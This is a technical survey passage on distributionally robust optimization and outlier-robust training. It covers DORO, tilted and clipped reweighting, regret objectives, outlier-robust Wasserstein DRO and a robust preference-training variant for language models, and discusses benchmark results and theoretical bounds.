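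Grouping also limits the influence of wrong labels. If 2% of the labels in every group are wrong, they have 2% of the total weight no matter how the adversary weights the groups. This protection disappears if the errors cluster in one group, because the adversary can then raise that group's weight. Known groups therefore solve only part of the problem, since someone has to know the groups, and one of them may be hard for reasons that more weight can't fix.

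### When the model fits every training point

Large networks raise a different difficulty. Słowik and Bottou (2022), in *On Distributionally Robust Optimization and Data Rebalancing*, showed that DRO amounts to training on a suitably reweighted data set. At a local minimum of a DRO problem with finitely many distributions, some fixed mixture of those distributions has an average loss with zero gradient. If no mixture did, there would be a direction that lowers the loss on every distribution at once, and moving that way would lower the maximum too. They extended the result to infinite sets under further conditions. (With nonconvex losses, the point may be a maximum of the mixture's loss instead of a minimum, but they expect this to be rare in large networks.)

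A network that has almost no loss on every training example also has almost no loss on any mixture of them. Many parameter settings achieve this, and reweighting the examples does not favor one over another. Regularization, whether explicit or built into the training procedure, determines which one the network ends up with.

*Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proved the convergence results described earlier for "generalized reweighting", which includes any method that trains on a weighted average of the losses, even if the weights change at every step. For linear models with squared loss, it also showed that this holds even when the weights don't settle at positive values, as long as the training loss reaches zero. The results therefore also apply to CVaR whenever CVaR training fits every point.

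Classification needs a separate argument because the logistic loss never quite reaches zero. The parameters of a linear model keep growing, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training points. This classifier doesn't depend on how the examples are weighted. Zhai and colleagues proved that reweighting methods converge to it if each example's weight converges to a positive value.

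Penalizing the parameters restores the effect of the example weights only to the extent that it worsens the fit to the training data. For very wide networks with squared loss, Zhai and colleagues showed that if the penalized model's training loss falls below t, its predictions differ from unpenalized ERM's by at most a constant multiple of √t. Słowik and Bottou explain the effect by treating regularization as data augmentation, which replaces each training example with a cloud of similar ones. The model cannot fit all the clouds perfectly, so some loss remains for the weights to rescale.

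Early stopping also leaves some training loss, so the best-epoch results on CelebA show DRO's performance before its advantage fades. Zhai and colleagues accept that early stopping lets such methods beat ERM on some easy tasks, but they cite two large benchmark studies in which the methods brought no significant improvement in real applications, even with early stopping. Their theorems assume training without early stopping and either linear models or extremely wide networks that behave almost like linear ones, so the theorems can guide expectations about ordinary deep networks but don't prove how they behave.

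A modeler who wants both a perfect fit and special treatment for small groups has to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues point to losses that fall off more slowly than the logistic loss, for which the final linear classifier depends on the weights, and to methods that require larger margins for smaller groups. More training data or a better pretrained starting point would also change the result.

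### Subtracting the loss that nobody can avoid

Suppose one group's photographs come from a bad camera, and no model can get its loss on them below 0.9. A good model can reach 0.1 on clear photographs. Model C has losses of 0.8 on the clear photographs and 0.9 on the bad ones, and model D has losses of 0.2 and 0.95. Worst-case training selects C because its largest loss is smaller, even though C's loss is 0.6 higher than D's on the clear photographs and only 0.05 lower on the bad ones.

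Słowik and Bottou address this with calibration terms. The objective becomes

min over θ of max over P of { E_P[ℓ(θ, Z)] − b_P },

where b_P is a number set separately for each distribution P. A natural choice is the lowest loss that any model of the same kind can achieve on P alone. With terms of 0.1 and 0.9, C has excess losses of 0.7 and 0, while D has 0.1 and 0.05, so D wins easily.

The b_P terms also help with label noise concentrated in one group, since the noise raises even the best model's loss there. The modeler should estimate b_P on held-out data, because a flexible model could memorize the wrong labels and make the attainable training loss look close to zero.

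Setting these terms is partly a moral decision. In an illustration by Słowik and Bottou with a linear classifier, ERM classified 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority correctly, while DRO classified 83% and 82% correctly. Whether that is an improvement depends on the use. They recommend first training on each group separately and asking whether the best achievable results are acceptable. If they are not, DRO cannot help, and the engineers should look for the cause, such as too little data. Without this check, they could set a high b_P and accept poor results for the group that DRO was supposed to protect. If the results are acceptable, the engineers can use DRO to look for a single model that comes close to the best result for each group. They should then release it on a trial basis and check its worst errors for groups they missed.

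This procedure does not work for adversarial training, because there are infinitely many possible perturbations and no one can train a separate model for each.

### Regret instead of loss

Giving every distribution in an ambiguity set its own calibration term leads to minimax regret. A decision's regret under a distribution is its expected loss minus the lowest expected loss of any decision under that distribution.

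*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization* (Fiechtner and Blanchet, 2025) illustrates the difference with a newsvendor who buys papers at 0.1 and sells them at 2. Demand is roughly normal with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and the adversary can shift this distribution by a Wasserstein distance of up to 10.

| Method | Papers ordered | Worst-case profit | Largest regret |
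|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 116.60 | 167.36 | 6.04 |
| DRO | 111.54 | 167.57 | 8.79 |
| Minimax regret | 125.48 | 166.55 | 3.07 |

DRO orders fewer papers than ERM because it prepares for low demand. This raises the worst-case profit by only 0.21 and the largest regret by 2.75. Missed sales cost much more than unsold papers, so the regret method orders more than ERM. It would order less than ERM if the purchase price were high enough, whereas DRO orders less as ρ grows whatever the prices are.

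Regret also gives less reason to abandon ERM. Fiechtner and Blanchet show that when the loss is smooth and ERM has a single solution, a small radius ρ typically moves the DRO solution by an amount proportional to ρ and the regret solution by much less. For one class of quadratic losses, ERM minimizes the largest regret at every radius. However, evaluating the largest regret is NP-hard even for simple piecewise-linear losses that ordinary Wasserstein DRO handles efficiently.

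Ordinary linear regression falls outside that quadratic class, because its loss multiplies the parameters by uncertain inputs before squaring. Nietert and Kuhn (2026), in *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression*, studied this case, in which the learner sees a perturbed version of the distribution it is evaluated on. ERM can have unlimited regret. DRO does better, but with m outputs and at least as many inputs, its regret can be about √m times the best achievable. The gap comes from unpredictable noise in the outputs. This noise adds the same amount to every model's loss and so cancels out of the regret, but it can still lead DRO to choose a badly inflated coefficient. With only a few outputs, DRO's regret is within a constant factor of the best achievable.

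Minimax regret achieves the best rate, and so does a much simpler method that adds ρ² times the squared spectral norm of the coefficient matrix (the most it can stretch a vector) to the ordinary loss. In simulations where the total number of inputs and outputs ranged from 20 to 400, DRO's regret grew with the square root of that total, while the regret of the two alternatives did not. Nietert and Kuhn then varied the ambiguity set's radius from 0.1 to 20 times the true perturbation budget. At very large radii, plain ERM beat all three robust methods, so changing the objective from loss to regret does not fix an ambiguity set that is far too large.

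### Choosing a set that is not too wide

The advice to use a narrower set is therefore sound, but it doesn't specify how narrow. Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026), in *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, argue that critics and defenders of DRO can hardly settle whether it is too conservative without measuring the benefit of its caution. Their measure, worst-case sensitivity, is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises as ρ grows from zero. For smooth divergences such as KL and χ², the worst-case loss rises in proportion to √ρ, and the sensitivity is proportional to the standard deviation of the loss.

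A modeler can solve the DRO problem at several radii and plot average loss against sensitivity. Where a small drop in sensitivity requires a large rise in average loss, it may be better to change the system than to enlarge the uncertainty set. Gotoh and colleagues give the example of a retailer who negotiates the right to return unsold stock.

Wrong labels can make the plot misleading. In the 1,000-point example from the previous section, the 20 mislabeled points account for about 76% of the variance of the loss. Most of the measured sensitivity would therefore come from wrong labels, and a modeler who accepted a trade-off to reduce it would mainly be fitting those labels.

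Other methods change which distributions the set contains. *On Over-Conservatism Under Low-Probability Extreme Events* (2026) addresses energy system planning, where conventional sets that allow for rare extreme events can lead to excessive investment. To counter this, it adds a KL term to a Wasserstein set. *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Diffusion Ambiguity Modeling* (2025) and *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) build their sets from generative models, which learn to produce new examples resembling the data. The aim is to include distributions that go beyond the training points but remain realistic. If the training data is contaminated, the generative model may learn to reproduce the outliers too, and the set would then be narrower but still contain the wrong distributions.

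## How do trimming and discounting methods work, and how well?

A method that handles both outliers in the training data and later distribution shifts has to clean the data first and then train against the worst-case shift. Most such methods clean the data by deleting or discounting the examples with the highest losses before the adversary can raise their weight.

### Optimism first, then pessimism

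Cleaning is the optimistic problem that Blanchet and colleagues contrast with DRO. They justify the optimism by the order of moves: nature has already corrupted the data, so the modeler can respond to it, whereas in DRO nature responds to the modeler. If R(P̂) is a set of distributions that the clean data might plausibly have had, the modeler solves

min over θ of min over Q in R(P̂) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

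This optimism can change an estimate from the mean to the median. Under squared loss, the ERM answer for the measurements 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 is their mean, 22. Suppose the modeler may also choose a positive weight ωᵢ for each of the n measurements, as long as the values of 1/ωᵢ add up to n². For any guess θ, the weights that minimize the total loss are inversely proportional to each measurement's distance from θ. Each weighted squared distance is then proportional to the distance itself, so the modeler minimizes absolute errors instead of squared ones, and the answer becomes the median, 3. Blanchet's review credits this result to Jiang and Xie.

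Outlier-robust DRO nests the pessimistic problem inside the optimistic one:

min over θ of min over P′ in R(P̂) of max over Q in B_ρ(P′) of E_Q[ℓ(θ, Z)].

The adversary still looks for the worst distribution, but it has to start from the cleaned distribution P′ instead of the raw data.

In *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics*, Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna (2024) object to the optimistic step, arguing that the min-min problem is the opposite of a robust one. Its supporters defend it by showing that it reproduces estimators already known to work, rather than deriving its protection from first principles.

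Chan and colleagues attribute the conflict between DRO and robust statistics to their different assumptions about clean data. DRO usually assumes nothing about it, so any extreme point might be genuine. If an adversary could have moved a fraction ε of the probability anywhere, the possible clean distributions include one that puts probability ε on a single point arbitrarily far away. With an unbounded loss, the worst case is then infinite for any ε above zero. A modeler who knows that the clean data follow a normal distribution with an unknown mean, for example, can rule out that distribution. Chan and colleagues argue that DRO's tendency to stress large losses disappears once the ambiguity set contains only distributions of the known type. For a broad class of problems in which the distribution's shape is known but its location isn't, they prove that the resulting set is never wider than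 a confidence interval built on Huber's 1964 estimator.

A method can remove outliers only if it assumes something about clean data. Most of the methods below assume that clean examples rarely have very high losses.

### DORO, step by step

Zhai and colleagues called their own method DORO, for distributional and outlier robust optimization. Its R(P̂) contains every distribution that remains after deleting a fraction ε of the data. The user sets ε along with α. Each training step then goes as follows:

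1. Draw a batch of n examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest εn of them, rounding down.
3. On the remaining examples, find the threshold η that minimizes the dual formula for the DRO loss.
4. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on θ.

A dropped example is left out of only that step and can be used the next time it appears. The iterative trimming on COMPAS was harsher because it deleted examples permanently.

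For CVaR, the four steps amount to skipping the worst fraction ε of points and averaging over the worst fraction α of the rest. The table applies this to the earlier example of 1,000 points with α = 0.05, treating them as one batch.

| ε | 20 mislabeled | 50 rare | 930 ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain CVaR) | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.03 | 0% | 82% | 18% |
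| 0.045 | 0% | 52% | 48% |
| 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At ε = 0.02, the true contamination level, DORO drops exactly the mislabeled points and the rare group gets all the weight. The same happens with the χ² and KL adversaries at the radii that match α = 0.05. At ε = 0.07, DORO also drops the whole rare group. The objective falls to 0.2, the loss on ordinary points, and the rare group has no influence, although it had 5% of the weight under ERM.

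Setting ε slightly too high does limited damage here, but setting it too low does more damage with the χ² adversary than with CVaR. At ε = 0.01, the ten mislabeled points that remain after trimming still get 36% of the χ² weight.

The number of outliers varies from batch to batch, so DORO often drops too few or too many examples. At ε = 0.005, it drops nothing from a batch of fewer than 200 examples and drops two from a batch of 400. If 0.5% of the data are outliers and they have the highest losses, about a third of batches of 400 contain three or more outliers, so at least one remains. About 40% contain fewer than two, so DORO drops at least one valid example.

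### What the theory guarantees

Zhai and colleagues assume that the loss is never negative and that very high losses are rare on clean data. Formally, for some order p and every model under consideration, E_P[ℓᵖ] is at most σᵖ. They compare the DORO model with the best possible DRO model trained on the clean distribution. The gap between their worst-case losses on clean data is at most

- a constant times σ · ε^(1 − 1/p) for CVaR, with p at least 2
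- a constant times σ · ε^(1/2 − 1/p) for χ², with p above 2.

The constants depend on α and p.

The exponents come from bounding how much a small slice of the data can add to the average loss. If the p-th moment is bounded, a slice of size ε can add at most σ · ε^(1 − 1/p). DORO may wrongly delete a valid slice of that size, or keep bad points whose losses are no higher than those in such a slice. The χ² adversary depends on squared losses, and the slice can add up to σ² · ε^(1 − 2/p) to their average. Taking the square root gives σ · ε^(1/2 − 1/p).

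With 1% contamination and a bounded fourth moment, the factor in the bound that depends on ε is 0.03 for CVaR and 0.32 for χ². Halving the contamination reduces the CVaR bound by about 40% but the χ² bound by only 16%. Zhai and colleagues also prove matching lower bounds for both. In some cases, no learner that sees only the contaminated distribution can improve on these bounds by more than a constant factor, so a better algorithm can't remove χ²-DRO's greater sensitivity to contamination under these assumptions.

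If only the second moment is bounded, deleting a fraction ε of the data could remove up to σ√ε/α from the average loss of a group with share α. At α = 0.05 and ε = 0.005, that is 1.4σ, which is more than the typical loss on clean data. Under this weak assumption, the guarantee is of little use for a rare group unless ε is well below α².

These theorems also describe the exact minimizer of the objective with unlimited data. The trimmed objective is generally nonconvex, so gradient descent may not find its minimum. *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) analyzes an algorithm that runs in reasonable time and handles both adversarial label noise and a changing mix of groups, but it covers only a single neuron and the learner has to know the groups. Even with one group, no polynomial-time algorithm in that setting can match the lowest achievable error, so the guarantee allows the error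 to be larger by a constant factor.

Another weakness of DORO is that it evaluates each example by its own loss. An adversary could plant many moderately wrong points that look harmless individually but together pull the model in one direction. This problem is familiar in robust statistics, where simple, efficient methods for estimating a mean in d dimensions have a squared error of about dε², which becomes serious when d is large.

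Blanchet's review describes a filter by Diakonikolas and colleagues that removes this dependence on d. It relies on the clean data being stable, meaning that deleting any fraction ε of them barely changes the mean, or the variance in any direction. If the data vary far too much along some direction, bad points must be responsible, so the filter removes points that lie far out in that direction and then checks again. Stability is a strong requirement, and a small valid group that lies far from the rest of the data would violate it.

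### Benchmark results

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on the same three data sets as plain DRO. The table gives test accuracies in percent, with average accuracy before the slash and worst-group accuracy after it.

| Data set | ERM | CVaR | CVaR-DORO | χ²-DRO | χ²-DORO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.3 / 68.8 | 68.5 / 68.2 | 69.4 / 69.1 | 67.9 / 67.3 | 69.6 / 69.2 |
| CelebA | 95.0 / 53.9 | 82.8 / 66.4 | 92.9 / 72.2 | 83.9 / 67.8 | 82.2 / 68.3 |
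| CivilComments-Wilds | 92.0 / 64.6 | 89.1 / 63.9 | 90.5 / 68.0 | 90.1 / 65.6 | 90.1 / 67.2 |

The best result came from CVaR-DORO on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 72.2% and recovered ten of the twelve points of average accuracy that plain CVaR had lost. The uncertainty on the 72.2% is about three points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. χ²-DORO did hardly any better than χ²-DRO on that data set. The theory predicts more trouble for χ², but three data sets are too few to confirm it.

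On COMPAS, most of the gain from trimming offset what DRO had lost, and both DORO methods were less than half a point better than ERM on the worst group. On the comments, CVaR-DORO was more than three points better than ERM on the worst group.

Trimming also made training steadier, though still much less steady than ERM. On CelebA, the standard deviation of average test accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 points to 4.0 for CVaR and from 8.9 to 1.6 for χ². The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy fell from 21.5 to 16.8 for CVaR and from 19.1 to 13.0 for χ².

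The comparison slightly favors DORO because it has an extra setting to tune, ε. DORO is the same as DRO when ε = 0, so searching over ε can't make it look worse than DRO on the validation set. On CelebA, the best ε was near 0.005, about a quarter of the contamination in the 1,000-point example.

Finding that value took a validation set with group labels, even though DORO is meant to work without them. Average validation accuracy would be a poor substitute because it favors ERM on CelebA. The validation loss of the worst few percent is no more reliable if the validation set contains wrong labels. DORO is still useful when group labels are affordable for a small validation set but not for the whole training set.

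### Capping the weight instead of deleting

Deleting an example is drastic, and sometimes it's the wrong decision. Kumar, Majmundar and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Re-weighted Gradient Descent via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, keep every example but limit how much weight it can gain. They start from the KL adversary's exponential weights and stop their growth at a clipping level L:

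weight = exp(min(ℓ, L) / (L + 1)).

The method computes these weights separately for each batch, so a training step takes about as much computation as an ordinary one. It adds only one new setting, L.

At L = 1, which Kumar and colleagues used in their main tests of the formula, no example can have more than 1.65 times the weight of an example with zero loss. In the 1,000-point example, the mislabeled points would get 2.9% of the weight and the rare group 7.2%, compared with 11.5% and 8.3% if only the cap were removed. Clipping therefore removes most of the extra weight on wrong labels and keeps some of the extra weight on the rare group. But ERM already gives the rare group 5%, so clipping also gives up most of what DRO is meant to achieve.

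Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of clipping on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The best accuracy without clipping was about one point lower than with L = 1, and accuracy declined as they raised L. They believe outliers are the reason, but they did not check which photographs got the high weights. The clipped method reached 79.1%, compared with 78.4% for ERM and 78.0% and 77.1% for two KL-based methods without clipping. (The paper's headline gain over ERM is 1.01 points, but the averages it reports differ by only 0.67.)

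They then flipped labels at random in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The table lists test accuracies in percent. The unclipped method is tilted empirical risk minimization (TERM), which trains against a KL adversary.

| Data set and share of flipped labels | ERM | TERM | With clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 76.8 | 58.7 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 40% | 70.8 | 73.2 | 88.9 |
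| CIFAR-100, 20% | 50.9 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 43.0 | 46.6 | 57.2 |

These results look very strong for clipping, but some are hard to explain. TERM's standard deviation on CIFAR-10 was 40 points at 20% noise and 32 points at 40% noise, so some runs must have collapsed while others went well. TERM also beat ERM in three of the four comparisons, even though it gives extra weight to mislabeled examples.

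The clipped method's lead over ERM, 14 to 18 points on CIFAR-10, is even stranger. Its weights never fall as the loss rises, so a wrong label with a high loss counts at least as much, relative to a correct one with a low loss, as it does under ERM. The cap can explain why the method beats TERM, but not why it beats ERM by this much.

Something else must have contributed. One factor may be the size of the training steps, which shrink as the losses fall because the weights don't sum to a fixed total. The baseline may also be weak. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ordinary training reached 83.8% on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong, seven points more than ERM did here, though with a different setup. Running ERM with the same step-size schedule would help separate these explanations.

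On data with correct labels but unequal classes, the gains were smaller and more believable. When the most common class in CIFAR-10 had 100 times as many examples as the rarest, the clipped method scored 73.7% and ERM 71.8%. When the ratio was ten to one, their scores were nearly equal.

### Tilting the loss the other way

TERM has a formula that covers both optimism and pessimism:

(1/t) · log( average of exp(tℓ) ).

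Each example's weight is proportional to exp(tℓ), where ℓ is its loss. A positive t gives the KL adversary with t = 1/τ, and the method approaches ERM as t approaches zero. A negative t lowers the weight of high-loss examples, which is the min-min version of KL-based DRO. Unlike DORO, this weighting has no sharp cutoff, so a small change in an example's loss can't suddenly exclude it. But a negative t defends only against outliers, and it also takes weight away from the rare group, as in the earlier 1,000-point example.

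TERM can also protect the rare group by using a negative tilt within each group and a positive tilt across groups. If the modeler knows which 50 points in the example belong to the rare group, setting t = −1 within the groups gives the mislabeled points about 0.05% of the weight in the majority group, and that group's loss is 0.22. The rare group's loss stays at 1.5, so a positive tilt across groups gives the rare group more weight. Kumar and colleagues point out that this works only if the learner knows the groups in advance.

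### Preference training for language models

The sign of the tilt is easy to overlook in a method labeled distributionally robust. One such method trains language models on pairs of answers to the same prompt, each labeled with the answer a person preferred. Some of these preference labels are wrong, because people misread answers or click the wrong one.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) treats such data as a classification problem. It measures how much more the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer than that of the rejected one, relative to a fixed reference model. A standard formula converts this margin into the model's probability for the recorded preference, and the loss ℓ is the negative logarithm of that probability.

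Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) proposed a variant called Dr. DPO in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*. It replaces the average loss with

−τ · log( average of exp(−ℓ/τ) ).

In the gradient of Dr. DPO, each pair has a weight proportional to exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pair's loss, so poorly fitted pairs get less weight. Dr. DPO is therefore a negatively tilted loss with t = −1/τ. It is optimistic in the sense used by Blanchet's review, although the paper's subtitle includes the term "distributionally robust".

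At τ = 1, the weight is the probability that the model assigns to the recorded preference. Under ordinary DPO, a pair's pull on the margin is one minus that probability, so a pair with a probability near zero has almost the strongest pull possible. Dr. DPO multiplies this pull by the probability, and by a factor common to all pairs, so the pull is strongest when the probability is 50%. A pair with a loss of 4 has a probability of about 2%, and its pull is only 7% of that maximum.

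Training usually starts with the model equal to the reference, so every pair initially has a probability of one half and the same weight. Dr. DPO can discount a wrong pair only after the model has learned enough from the other pairs to give it a low probability. If wrong pairs are common or follow a pattern, the model may learn them first, causing Dr. DPO to discount the correct ones.

Reversing the sign would make the method pessimistic, so that it raises the weight of poorly fitted pairs. That would make sense if the records were accurate and the concern were a change in whose preferences count. Dr. DPO can discount the sincere preferences of a minority with unusual tastes along with careless clicks, because both can produce the same high losses.

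### When one example's loss depends on the others

DORO sorts examples by their loss, so it needs a separate loss for each one. Survival models often lack separate losses. The standard Cox loss compares each person who dies with everyone who was still under observation at that time, so removing one person changes the terms for many others.

Kim and colleagues solve this with two sets of weights. The adversary's weights determine how much each person counts in training. The cleaning weights determine a ceiling for each of the adversary's weights, equal to the cleaning weight divided by α. Training repeats three updates:

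- The adversary raises the weights that would increase the total loss the most, up to their ceilings.
- If a person's weight is stuck at its ceiling and raising it would still increase the loss unusually fast, the method lowers the ceiling.
- After several rounds of this, the model takes a gradient step using the adversary's weights.

The limit on the cleaning weights prevents the method from discarding more than a fraction ε of the data. When the loss is a plain sum over examples, the method reduces to CVaR-DORO.

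In the simulation with 2% outliers, the method with ε = 0.05 and α = 0.1 reached a worst-group C-index of about 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the standard Cox model. So greatly overestimating the contamination did no obvious harm, at least with a minority group of 8%.

The table shows worst-group C-indices on real patients after some survival times were deliberately corrupted. FLC is a data set of survival times and blood measurements from the general population. Robust Cox discounts outliers but does nothing to help neglected groups. DRO here is the χ² version that splits the sample.

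| Data set and model | Cox | Robust Cox | DRO | Coupled method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METABRIC, linear | 0.501 | 0.562 | 0.574 | 0.613 |
| METABRIC, neural network | 0.508 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.585 |
| FLC, linear | 0.618 | 0.611 | 0.626 | 0.631 |
| FLC, neural network | 0.623 | 0.602 | 0.624 | 0.630 |

On METABRIC, the coupled method beat both of the methods it combines. With linear models, discounting outliers alone achieved a little more than half of the coupled method's gain over the standard model. The coupled method stayed ahead when Kim and colleagues enlarged the network's hidden layer from two units to four, eight and sixteen. On FLC, the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, so they don't show that the method helps.

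The C-index does not measure the accuracy of the predicted survival probabilities, which fell on FLC. For linear models, the integrated Brier score, which measures the error in these probabilities, rose from 0.100 to 0.119. A hospital may accept this if it uses the model to decide whom to treat first, but should not if it uses the model to tell patients their chances of survival.

Tuning on the worst 10% of validation losses requires no group labels, so the method is easier to use than DORO, which Zhai and colleagues tuned with group labels. However, Kim and colleagues corrupted only the training data. In practice, the process that produced the outliers would probably affect the validation set too, and the worst 10% of losses would then include bad records.

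In all the methods so far, the adversary changes weights. *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Huang, Lei and Shi, 2026) combines a cleaning step with an adversary that changes the inputs themselves, for instance by rotating an image. The cleaning step uses statistical evidence to reduce the influence of suspicious examples, and a separate step based on geometry protects the model against changes to the remaining inputs. The steps are separate because methods designed for one problem tend to fail when both occur, partly because they treat unusual but valid examples as harmful. In experiments on synthetic data and on CIFAR-10 with mixed corruptions, the nested method did better than several existing ones. Kim and colleagues note that it requires a loss that adds up over examples, so it doesn't apply directly to the Cox model.

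## What can be guaranteed when the adversary moves points and the data are corrupted?

The Wasserstein adversary can't give outliers extra weight, but a few distant ones can force the modeler to use a much larger ball.

### What a few distant points cost

If a fraction ε of the data lies a distance D from where it belongs, the Wasserstein distance between the recorded data and the truth is at most εD. Suppose the inputs to a regression problem are standard normal, the label always equals the input, and a faulty sensor records 1% of the inputs as 50. The recorded data then lie at a Wasserstein distance of about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 from the truth. A Wasserstein ball around the recorded data that is large enough to contain the truth also lets the adversary move every input by half a standard deviation, or move another 1% of the inputs to 50.

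Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, build on a known result that shows what this does to training. For a linear model with absolute error, and an adversary that moves inputs but not labels, the worst-case loss is

average loss + ρ|θ|,

where θ is the slope. On the recorded data, ERM minimizes about 0.79|1 − θ| + 0.5|θ|. The first term comes from the correct inputs and the second from the faulty ones. ERM picks a slope of 1, which is right. DRO with ρ = 0.5 adds another 0.5|θ|, and its slope drops to about 0.02, so the model almost ignores its input.

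A much smaller ρ would keep the right slope, but the ball would no longer contain the true distribution. A smaller ρ also wouldn't help against worse outliers. If the sensor had recorded 100 instead of 50, ERM would have failed too, because the average loss gives an outlier the same weight as any other point.

The loss function also affects whether the worst case is finite. Under the order-1 Wasserstein distance, the version described so far, the adversary can move a fraction ρ/R of the data by a distance R, which is an average movement of ρ. Absolute error rises by about ρ|θ|, however large R is. Squared error rises by about ρθ²R, which grows without limit as R increases. Li and colleagues prove that a loss growing like any power above one has an infinite worst case under this distance, even if the data are clean and ρ is tiny. The order-2 distance limits the average squared movement and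 so keeps the worst case finite for squared error, but it makes the sensor problem worse because the distance to the truth becomes √0.01 × 50 = 5.

### Removing some of the data before measuring distance

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, changed the distance so that a few outliers can't dominate it. Their version is

W_ε(P̂, Q) = min over P′ with TV(P′, P̂) ≤ ε of W(P′, Q).

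TV is the total variation distance, and the condition TV ≤ ε means that P′ can be any distribution obtained by replacing up to a fraction ε of the data. After this replacement, the formula measures how far the points have to move. In the sensor example, replacing the faulty 1% reduces the distance to the truth from 0.5 to zero.

However, the adversary can use the same freedom to replace 1% of good data with new outliers. The ambiguity set therefore has a second condition:

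{ Q in G : W_ε(P̂, Q) ≤ ρ },

where G is a class of plausible clean distributions. The main choice for G requires a variance of at most 1 in every direction. In one dimension, this prevents 1% of the points from lying more than about 10 away from the rest, because 0.01 × 10² = 1.

The same arithmetic explains the guarantee. In d dimensions, a fraction ε of the points can lie at a distance of up to about √(d/ε) without breaking the variance limit, and moving them back costs ε√(d/ε) = √(dε). Nietert and colleagues prove that the excess risk of their model, meaning its expected loss on the clean distribution minus the lowest achievable, is at most a constant times

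L · (ρ + √(dε)).

L measures how quickly the best model's loss can change as a data point moves. This bound depends only on the best model, whereas DORO's theory needs a moment condition on every model under consideration. A matching lower bound shows that no other method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor for every family of such losses.

The bound improves if the clean data have tails as light as those of a normal distribution. The outlier term then falls to about ε√(d + log(1/ε)). With d = 10 and ε = 0.01, that is 0.04 instead of 0.32. If the best model's loss depends on only k linear combinations of the data, k replaces d. For linear regression with one output, k is 1.

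Sampling error is harder to avoid. In the standard analysis, ρ must be at least the distance between the clean sample and the distribution it came from, which shrinks only as √d · n^(−1/d). In ten dimensions, halving this distance takes about a thousand times as much data. Nietert and colleagues show that a smaller ρ can suffice, but only under extra conditions that may be hard to verify.

### How the calculation drops an outlier

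To make the problem computable, Nietert and colleagues first find a rough center z₀ by taking a trimmed mean of each coordinate. They then require the adversary's distribution to have a mean squared distance from z₀ of at most σ², and they let the adversary delete a fraction ε of the data but not replace it. For the order-1 distance, the worst-case loss equals

min over λ₁, λ₂ ≥ 0 of { λ₁σ² + λ₂ρ + CVaR₁₋ε[ v(Z) ] },

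v(Z) = max over ξ of { ℓ(θ, ξ) − λ₁‖ξ − z₀‖² − λ₂‖ξ − Z‖ }.

The adversary moves each data point Z to the location ξ that maximizes the loss minus two penalties, one for the distance moved and one for ending up far from the center. CVaR at level 1−ε then drops the lowest ε fraction of these penalized losses and averages the rest.

DORO drops the highest losses, whereas this formula drops the lowest values, which are losses minus penalties. A distant outlier either stays where it is and incurs a large penalty for its distance from z₀, or moves back toward z₀ and incurs a large penalty for the move. Its value is low in both cases, so the average leaves it out. Without the penalty for distance from z₀, which λ₁ controls, the formula would drop well-fitted points and keep the outliers.

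When the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions, as absolute error is, the problem becomes a convex program that standard software can solve. The user needs to know roughly how far the ordinary points have moved, and either ε or σ. Upper bounds on all three also work but give a weaker guarantee.

Nietert and colleagues tested the method on linear regression with 10 to 100 examples. They shifted 90% of the labels by 0.1. In the other 10% of the examples, they multiplied the inputs by 8 and the labels by −64, so these examples fit a line with a slope eight times too steep and with the wrong sign. The method had low excess risk when they set ε to 10%, the true fraction of corrupted examples, or to 20%, but not when they set it to zero.

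### Soft penalties from unbalanced transport

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Outlier-Robust Distributionally Robust Optimization via Unbalanced Optimal Transport*, replaced the fixed allowance ε with a price. Their distance from the data P̂ to a distribution P is

min over P̄ of { W(P, P̄) + β · KL(P̄, P̂) }.

The adversary can reweight the data into P̄ and then move the points. Reweighting adds β to the distance for each unit of KL divergence. Removing outliers that make up a fraction ε of the data gives a divergence of −log(1−ε), however far away the outliers are. In the sensor example, the true distribution is therefore at a distance of about 0.01β, whether the faulty reading is 50 or 5,000.

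Reweighting can also give outliers more weight, so a small distance isn't enough. Wang and colleagues add a score h(ξ) that the user designs to be large for likely outliers, for example the distance from a robust estimate of the mean. The adversary maximizes expected loss minus expected score, minus λ times the distance from the data. This maximum has a closed form:

λβ · log( average of exp( f(Z)/(λβ) ) ),

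f(Z) = max over ξ of { ℓ(θ, ξ) − h(ξ) − λc(ξ, Z) },

where c is the cost of moving a point. This is the KL adversary's exponential weighting with τ = λβ, except that the score lowers the weight of suspicious points.

Their regression experiments used λ = 10, β = 6 and a score of five times the distance from the center, with corruption much like that of the earlier study. If an example with a label of 1 and ten inputs of typical size is corrupted, its label becomes −64, its distance from the center is about 69, and its error under the true model is 72. It would have 3.3 times the weight of a perfectly fitted point without the score, but the score reduces its weight to about 1.4% of that of the uncorrupted version.

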